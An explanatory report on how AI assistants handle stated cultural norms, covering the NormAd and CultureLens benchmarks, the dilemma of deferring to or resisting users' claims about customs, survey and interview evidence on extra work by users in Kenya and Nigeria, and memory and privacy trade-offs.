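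The models may also not have learned to check norms against their knowledge. Before it saw any request examples, the trained Llama followed 80 percent of true norms and resisted 80 percent of false ones even when the prompt named no country. It can't have compared those norms with a country's customs, because it didn't know which country it was. It may have learned what customs in the Cultural Atlas tend to be like, or how false norms in this dataset tend to be worded. One language model wrote all the false norms, so their style won't match that of a mistaken travel page.

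For the eight countries left out of training, the same Llama model gave the right advice 68 percent of the time when told only the country and 86 percent when also given a false norm. The false norm presumably helped because there were only two possible customs, so rejecting one left the other. Real customs often have more than two versions, and then knowing that a claim is false doesn't reveal which version is true.

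### What the tests count as true

NormAd and CultureLens both count a norm as true if it appears in the Cultural Atlas, a guide made to teach the Australian public about other cultures. According to Rao and colleagues, its makers interviewed community members, with translators, and had community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. But Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the guide records only the dominant account of each country and leaves out differences between regions and classes.

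Both benchmarks are built on the same guide, so neither can independently confirm the other's results. Human raters checked that the scenarios in CultureLens fit the guide's entries, but that doesn't show whether the entries accurately describe people. The guide also favours customs that an outsider would notice or ask about, and models may well have been trained on it. Both benchmarks use English prompts. CultureLens covers 75 countries, including Kenya and Ethiopia but none in West Africa. Neither benchmark includes customs that no guide has recorded, which are the ones users most need to explain.

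Treating each country as one culture also means that some of the "false" norms are true for some people. Some Indonesian families surely open presents as the guests arrive. Training a model to reject every statement that contradicts the Atlas teaches it to tell those families they are wrong about their own customs.

### Defer or resist

Arif and colleagues warn that a model that follows any norm it is told can spread false claims about a culture, while a model trained to resist can dismiss someone describing a real custom of their own community. The problem can be set out in steps:

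1. A sentence about a custom may be true or false, and its wording doesn't reliably show which.
2. The model can check the sentence only against what it already knows, or against other sources with gaps of their own.
3. For an underrepresented culture, the model knows little, so its check is unreliable.
4. If it defers to the sentence anyway, it repeats the errors of web pages and misinformed visitors, and it has no knowledge with which to catch them.
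5. If it trusts its own prior instead, it contradicts people who describe their community correctly, most often where their customs differ from its default.

Either policy therefore does the most harm to people from the cultures that the model knows least.

The measured gains and losses are less evenly balanced than this suggests. Training gained 46 to 72 points on false norms and lost 5 to 7 on true ones, so it improves the average answer if more than about 7 to 12 percent of stated norms are false, depending on the model and the countries. Web pages could easily be wrong that often, but people describing how their own families celebrate birthdays probably aren't, so the same training could help with retrieved text and hurt when users state their own norms. This estimate leaves out the much larger loss on personal requests, and the gain on false norms may shrink outside the dataset.

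The third step also matters more for some countries than for others. Suppose that a custom has two possible versions, that the source is right with probability p and the model with probability k, and that they make mistakes independently. If they disagree, the chance that the source is right is:

p(1 − k) / [p(1 − k) + (1 − p)k]

This exceeds one half whenever p is greater than k. With invented values for p and k, the chances are:

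| Source of the stated norm | Little-known culture (k = 0.55) | Well-known culture (k = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone describing their own community (p = 0.95) | 94% | 50% |
| A web page of middling quality (p = 0.70) | 66% | 11% |

A model should therefore defer to almost anyone when its knowledge of a culture is thin, and correct the web page when its knowledge is good. Training it to resist equally for every culture would make it resist in the first case, when it should defer. The untrained models resisted somewhat more often for countries they had better knowledge of (correlations of 0.31 to 0.56 across the 75 countries), but the word "guide" in the prompt overwhelmed this effect.

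### Different sentences about the same gift

One way out of the dilemma is to treat sentences differently depending on what they are. Four people might write to an assistant about opening gifts at an Indonesian party:

- A parent in Jakarta writes, "My daughter wants to open each present as it arrives." This is a personal request and makes no claim about Indonesia, so the assistant should put it in the schedule, perhaps noting that some guests may be surprised.
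- Another parent writes, "In our family, we open presents straight away." This is a claim about a custom, but the parent is the best available authority on it, and the Atlas has nothing to say about this family.
- A visitor writes, "I'm going to a party in Jakarta, where people open gifts immediately." This is also a claim about a custom, from someone with no special knowledge. The visitor may embarrass the host by urging them to unwrap the present, so a correction would be useful.
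- A retrieved page says that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Nobody in the conversation vouches for it. The assistant should compare it with other sources and with what it knows, and tell the user where the claim came from if it remains unsure.

The distinction solves much of the problem. The dilemma does not apply to requests, and the experiment with Llama suggests that models can learn to recognise at least the plainly worded ones. Developers can also separate retrieved text from the user's words, because their own system put it in the prompt. But labelling the retrieved text would not be enough, since the label "guide" made models more credulous. Models would also need training in which labelled sources are sometimes wrong.

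Claims about a custom remain difficult because the assistant often can't tell whether the second parent or the visitor is speaking. Either could say "People open gifts immediately here." Users can also be wrong about their own community, particularly if they grew up abroad or are planning for relatives of another generation or religion. And if models learned to trust anyone who says "in our family", people could use the phrase to get a false claim accepted.

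How much this matters depends on whom the answer affects. Rao and colleagues argue that models should adapt to the preferences users provide rather than impose cultural norms on them. For a party in the user's own home, that principle is enough, because the schedule is the same whether "we open presents straight away" describes a tradition or a wish. If the user asks how to behave in someone else's home, the host's expectations count too, and an assistant that knows little about them could suggest asking the host.

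## The work that falls on users in Kenya and Nigeria, and whether it is fair to ask for it

A user can fix a party schedule with one sentence about when to open the gifts, but someone whose customs, language or institutions seldom match an assistant's assumptions has to write such sentences again and again, then check whether the assistant acted on them. Researchers have studied this work in Kenya and Nigeria through a survey of how common the problems are and interviews about how people get round them.

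### What the survey counted

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 79 percent of whom used AI tools every day. They use "alignment debt" to mean the burden on users when a system doesn't fit their circumstances. They measured it with a single question about the challenges or concerns people have with AI tools. Respondents could tick several answers, which the researchers sorted into four kinds of debt.

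Cultural and linguistic debt is the effort users make to rephrase, or to sound more "standard", when a system misunderstands their speech or customs. Infrastructural debt comes from slow or expensive connections. Epistemic debt comes from answers that users can't trust without checking, and interaction debt comes from having to learn how to prompt. The table covers the 385 people the researchers could classify. The last two columns show how many people checked the assistant's answers against another source.

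| Kind of debt | Survey answers that counted | Share of users | Checked answers, with this debt | Checked answers, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands my accent or language; lacks cultural awareness; is biased; feels judgmental or rude | 51.9% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger signal; takes too long to load | 43.1% | 80.7% | 87.2% |
| Epistemic | Gives wrong answers; shares misinformation; doesn't show its sources or thinking | 33.8% | 91.5% | 80.8% |
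| Interaction | I struggle with prompting or being understood | 14.0% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The 51.9 percent includes much more than misread customs. About 21 percent of respondents said that AI tools lack cultural awareness, and 29 percent said that the tools misunderstand their accent or language. Telling an assistant about Kenyan customs won't stop it from mishearing a Kenyan accent, which takes better speech recognition. The researchers define epistemic debt to include locally irrelevant information, but none of its three survey answers mentions locality. The most common answer, at 19 percent, was that the tool doesn't show its sources or thinking, a complaint that users in any country might have.

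People with epistemic debt checked answers more often than others, and this was the only statistically significant difference in checking. Distrust may lead people to check, but people who check also find more mistakes, so checking could instead cause the distrust. Users with more kinds of debt also consulted more sources, from an average of 1.48 for those with one kind to 1.95 for those with three. But the correlation is weak (0.147), and the number of debts accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how users rank on checking. Epistemic debt is included in that count and may produce much of the link by itself.

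People with connection problems checked slightly less than others. This difference could be due to chance, but Oyemike and colleagues plausibly suggest that it arises because checking needs the same connection. If they are right, a low rate of checking can be a sign of hardship.

The survey didn't measure how much time this work takes. It relied on self-reports, and someone could tick a concern without having done any extra work because of it. About 95 percent of respondents were under 35 and most had higher education, so the researchers expect the burden to be heavier among other users. People who had given up on AI tools were unlikely to take part.

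The survey also has no comparison group from a country that AI systems serve well. Roughly 85 percent of respondents checked AI answers elsewhere, mostly on Google, but the figure might be just as high in Britain. The results show that these problems are common among Kenyan and Nigerian users, but not that they are more common there than elsewhere.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared Indian and American writers. Both groups wrote faster with AI suggestions, but the Indian writers had to accept more of them to get a similar benefit. They may have kept relying on suggestions after these stopped being useful, or the suggestions may have needed more editing to suit them.

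### How people repair an answer

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) describes what the work involves, based on interviews with 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The paper's account of what the tools couldn't do is therefore out of date, but the ways people dealt with the failures may have changed less.

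Many participants rewrote text so that it sounded like them. A sales lead with dyslexia used ChatGPT for most emails and valued its professional English, but still edited the drafts to restore a personal voice. Others added local details to the prompt. The head of an outdoor recreation company got better hiking itineraries by naming the exact mountain.

Some users kept the AI's general idea but replaced the content. A business adviser with a weekly radio segment asked ChatGPT for topics, then looked for real examples among entrepreneurs who speak Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. A partner at a Kenyan law firm found that the tools gave "Americanised" answers and missed a scanned court case that changed how a statute should be read. The firm's staff had to return to the statutes and parliamentary reports, and a librarian checked the official gazette for changes to the law.

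Correcting the assistant didn't always help. A colleague at the same firm asked it for the origin story of the Meru, a Kenyan people. After a correction it gave a second version, and then a third. The colleague couldn't tell which to believe and concluded that the assistant was a poor research tool.

Other people changed their behaviour or gave up. Some avoided their usual mixing of languages or switched to English. The head of the outdoor company abandoned a voice feature that handled names like London and Everest better than local ones. The same person paid for a tool for a month, then stopped because the results didn't sound original and it seemed that training the tool would take a long time.

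These repairs have to be weighed against the tool's benefits. A financial consultant said that two-hour tasks now took 30 or 40 minutes. Suppose a draft saves a writer in Ohio 80 minutes, and a writer in Nairobi saves the same but spends 20 minutes on local repairs. Both are better off, but the writer in Nairobi gains a quarter less. If the repairs would take more than 80 minutes, the writer in Nairobi would sensibly stop using the tool and then report no repair work, so a measure of repair time alone would miss the worst failures.

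Users in Ohio would have had to do some of this work too. Participants complained of robotic prose and links that led nowhere, and they checked facts before sending anything to a client. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this checking "release work", and anyone answerable to clients has to do it. The study also has no comparison group, and it recruited only people who already used the tools at least three times a week.

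### The case that this is unfair

The argument that users shouldn't have to do this work rests on three claims about the facts, but it also needs a claim about cost and a moral principle:

1. The extra work arises from gaps in the system.
2. It falls mainly on people whom the system already serves worse.
3. They did not choose it.
4. The provider could take over much of the work at a reasonable cost.
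5. Under those conditions, leaving the work to users is unfair.

The system's gaps clearly cause some of the work, such as correcting an American answer to a question about Kenyan law. Other work comes from problems the developer isn't responsible for, such as a weak mobile signal, although a tool that used less data would make the signal matter less.

The survey covers only two countries, so it can't show that the work falls mainly on people who are already worse served. Arif and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that models' default advice fits English-speaking countries best, which leaves users elsewhere with more to correct. Those users may also get less for their effort if the model knows little about their culture.

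Whether users chose the work is more debatable. Nobody forced these business owners to use ChatGPT, and many were glad to have it. But they didn't choose its faults by choosing to use it, just as a wheelchair user who shops at a store with steps hasn't chosen the steps. Doing without the tool may also become harder as clients get used to fast replies. One trainer in the interviews described clients who expected something in three days and got it in three hours.

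Providers could take over some of the work. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight non-profit services in seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, among them a farming adviser and a text-message service for women's health. Developers, subject experts and field workers adapted the systems to local languages and practices, so individual users didn't have to do it all. People's labour mattered more than technical skill alone in making the systems safe and effective.

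Each of these services covered a defined subject, while a general assistant has to handle any subject, from weddings to tax. When a provider does the adapting, someone still has to do the work. Moving that work from users to local field staff makes it fairer only if the provider pays the staff properly.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when a provider's effort would save time overall. Suppose 100,000 users each explain the same custom ten times, at 30 seconds a time, which takes them about 8,300 hours in total. If the provider could learn the custom by interviewing 200 people for two hours each, the interviews would take 400 hours. For a community with only 500 users, the explanations take about 42 hours, so the interviews would take more time than they save.

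The most efficient choice is therefore to leave the smallest communities to explain themselves. That may not be fair, because each of those 500 people does as much extra work as each of the 100,000. How much a provider should spend to spare them that work is a moral question that the calculation can't settle.

### Whether it amounts to exploitation

In *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), the philosopher Nora Berenstain describes a related wrong, which occurs when privileged people compel marginalized people to educate them about the oppression they face. The work is unpaid and often unrecognised, and it takes time and energy from other things.

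Berenstain gives the example of Amina, a Black woman who tells a white stranger not to touch her hair. Ben, a white acquaintance, then asks Amina why she was so rude. Amina can either do the tiring work of explaining or refuse and risk looking like an "angry Black woman", which Berenstain calls a double bind. If she explains, Ben may still doubt her, and then she has to defend her account as well.

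Some of this applies to people who use an AI assistant. Users who explain their customs aren't paid, and they lose time they could spend on other work. If the assistant keeps nothing from the conversation, they have to explain again next time, much as Berenstain's educators find that their efforts come to nothing. The assistant can also doubt what they say, since models in Arif and colleagues' tests were more likely to reject a true custom when the prompt didn't name the country.

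The analogy also weakens because explaining when to open presents is rarely painful, while explaining racism to someone who may deny it often is. A user who closes the chat window doesn't face the kind of social penalty that Amina does, although an employee whose manager requires the tool is less free to leave. Amina bears the burden of educating Ben and he gets the benefit, whereas the user who explains a custom gets a better party schedule. The company also gains if it keeps a customer or trains later models on the conversation.

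A misread user therefore usually isn't a victim of exploitation in Berenstain's sense. The broader definition in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) fits better. It covers marginalized people who are systematically overburdened with the work of supplying knowledge, such as educating others about oppression, but it still specifies that the work is unpaid and often unsafe. Much of the extra work in Kenya and Nigeria is unpaid but not unsafe, and one can object to how unevenly it falls without calling it exploitation.

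Applying the term too broadly could do harm. In *Epistemic Entrapment*, a master's-level critique of Berenstain, Neal (2018) accepts that people should avoid some ways of asking but argues that the theory creates further barriers. If developers treated every question about customs as an imposition, an assistant would stop asking and go back to guessing.

### What is reasonable to ask

Every user has to supply some context. The parent in Ohio must tell the assistant how old the child is, how many guests are coming and whether anyone has a nut allergy. Training data couldn't provide those facts, and it is fair to ask for them. The complaint is about context that only some users have to add. The Indonesian parent has to give the same details and also explain what a birthday party there is like.

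People are also the best authority on their own norms. A provider that tried to spare users all the explaining would have to rely on guides and averages, which would be wrong for some families. This is a strong reason to let users correct the assistant and to have it ask about customs that vary within a country, but a weaker reason to make each user explain what millions of people do.

Asking someone a question can be a form of respect, because it treats their knowledge as worth having. Dunne and Kotsonis (2022), in *Epistemic exploitation in education*, agree that privileged people may ask marginalized people about their oppression, and note that such requests can bring in voices that others have ignored. They consider a request exploitative when the person asking takes for granted that the other person owes an explanation.

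They illustrate this with a professor who invites an academic to speak publicly about living with mental illness. The academic politely declines because of other work. The professor writes back about the important people who will attend, then suggests that the academic owes it to fellow sufferers to speak. It was acceptable to invite the academic, but not to keep pressing after they declined.

An assistant can ask respectfully by letting the user skip the question, as in "Should the host open the gifts as they arrive, or later? I can also suggest something." Requiring users to enter their nationality and religion in a form before planning a party shows little respect, and so does ignoring their answers or asking only users with foreign-sounding names.

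Users outside the assistant's default culture could reasonably want more questions than the average user does, because without those questions the assistant will often give them a wrong answer. Oyemike and colleagues recommend short clarifying questions for this reason, among other changes. They suggest that the assistant ask them after its first response, so that users don't have to predict every detail it will need.

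### Whether telling it once is enough

Users would have much less work if they had to explain themselves only once. Assistants can draw on earlier conversations, so a user who has mentioned living in Lagos shouldn't have to say so again. This works only if the assistant finds the right fact when it is relevant to a new request.

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,936 questions whose answers depend on something about the user, such as location, religion, age or health. The user never states the fact outright, so the AI system has to infer it from one or more earlier conversations, usually about another subject. For example, a user might ask for nacho toppings when the only clue that some meats are unsuitable is a reference to Ramadan months before.

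Long histories don't always fit into a prompt, so many systems first search for the earlier conversations closest in meaning to the new question. On 895 of the hardest questions, with 200 earlier conversations to search, a standard system put the right conversation in its top five results 0.7 percent of the time, while picking five at random would have found it 2.5 percent of the time. The best system, which also summarised past conversations, did so 3.2 percent of the time.

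These results are poor partly because Okite and colleagues deliberately chose clues from conversations unlike the question and surrounded them with conversations that resembled it. The results therefore show how this kind of search fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. If a user had explained the gifts while planning last year's party, the same search would probably find that conversation this year, because both are about parties. It would be much less likely to find a remark about the family's religion made in a chat about opening hours.

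The researchers also removed the search step and gave four models the user's messages from 50 earlier conversations. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, and none was its developer's largest. The table shows how often, on average, their answers suited the user.

| What the models received | All questions | Location questions | Religion questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 46% | 10% | 25% |
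| The user's messages from 50 conversations | 52% | not reported | not reported |
| Only the conversations containing the clue | 76% | 83% | 55% |
| The fact itself | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Giving the models a user's full conversation history helped only a little, and it helped less as the history grew longer. Qwen's answers suited the user 60 percent of the time with five earlier conversations but 48 percent of the time with 200, which was barely better than with no history. Even when the models received only the conversation that contained the clue, they often missed it, especially if the clue concerned religion.

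The last row supports the idea of telling the assistant once, provided that the system saves the fact plainly and includes it in later prompts. A line such as "I live in Nigeria" in a saved profile should work far better than hoping that the assistant will pick up hints. (Including it in every prompt has its own cost if the model lets it affect unrelated answers.)

Saving a user's country doesn't supply customs that the model never learned, so a user whose culture it barely knows still has to explain each custom once. The Indonesian parent could save "I am from Indonesia", but might then have to explain the customs for gifts in March, a wedding in June and condolences in October.

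The religion scores also need caution, because the judging model checked whether each answer fitted the "likely norms" of people of the user's religion. An answer could earn full marks by treating the user as a typical believer, even if that user would have wanted something else. With a saved label, the system could repeat that mistake in every future conversation.

### What the assistant keeps on file

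Saving facts about users reduces their work but puts their privacy at risk. Location, ethnicity and religion are among the most useful facts for predicting customs, but ethnicity and religion are also among the most dangerous to leak where people face violence or discrimination because of them. Okite and colleagues used invented users in their test and acknowledge that several of the attributes in it are sensitive.

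Respondents to the survey could tick "Shares my data without consent", but the researchers treated privacy as a separate problem and didn't count it towards any kind of debt. One sales lead who was interviewed let ChatGPT draft emails but refused to give it monthly sales figures. People may be similarly careful about their religion. If so, they have to either accept a worse answer or explain only as much as each request needs.

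Like the typing, this burden falls unevenly. Users whose habits differ from the default may have to store sensitive facts about their origins or beliefs on a company's servers to get suitable answers, which other users get without storing any.

Users can reduce the risk by saving preferences instead of identities. "No pork or alcohol in recipes" is enough for a meal plan, and "we open presents after the guests leave" is enough for a party. They also don't tell the model to treat the user as a typical member of a group. But a preference can still hint at the user's religion, and each one covers only a few requests.

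Abdulhamid and colleagues propose that workers should own a saved profile of their writing voice, which they can inspect, edit and carry between sessions. The researchers also want place and language settings to persist where users can see them. The same controls would suit saved facts about a user's customs, particularly if users could choose which requests each fact applies to. The parent could then let the assistant use the family's religion for meals and celebrations but not for job applications.

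These controls work for facts that users have chosen to save, but not for facts the assistant infers. A system that did well on *LUCid* could work out someone's religion from a passing mention of Ramadan. That would spare the user an explanation, but a user who had deliberately left religion out of their profile could still get answers based on it. To prevent this, the assistant would have to show users what it has inferred about them and let them block the use of those inferences, as well as delete what they typed.
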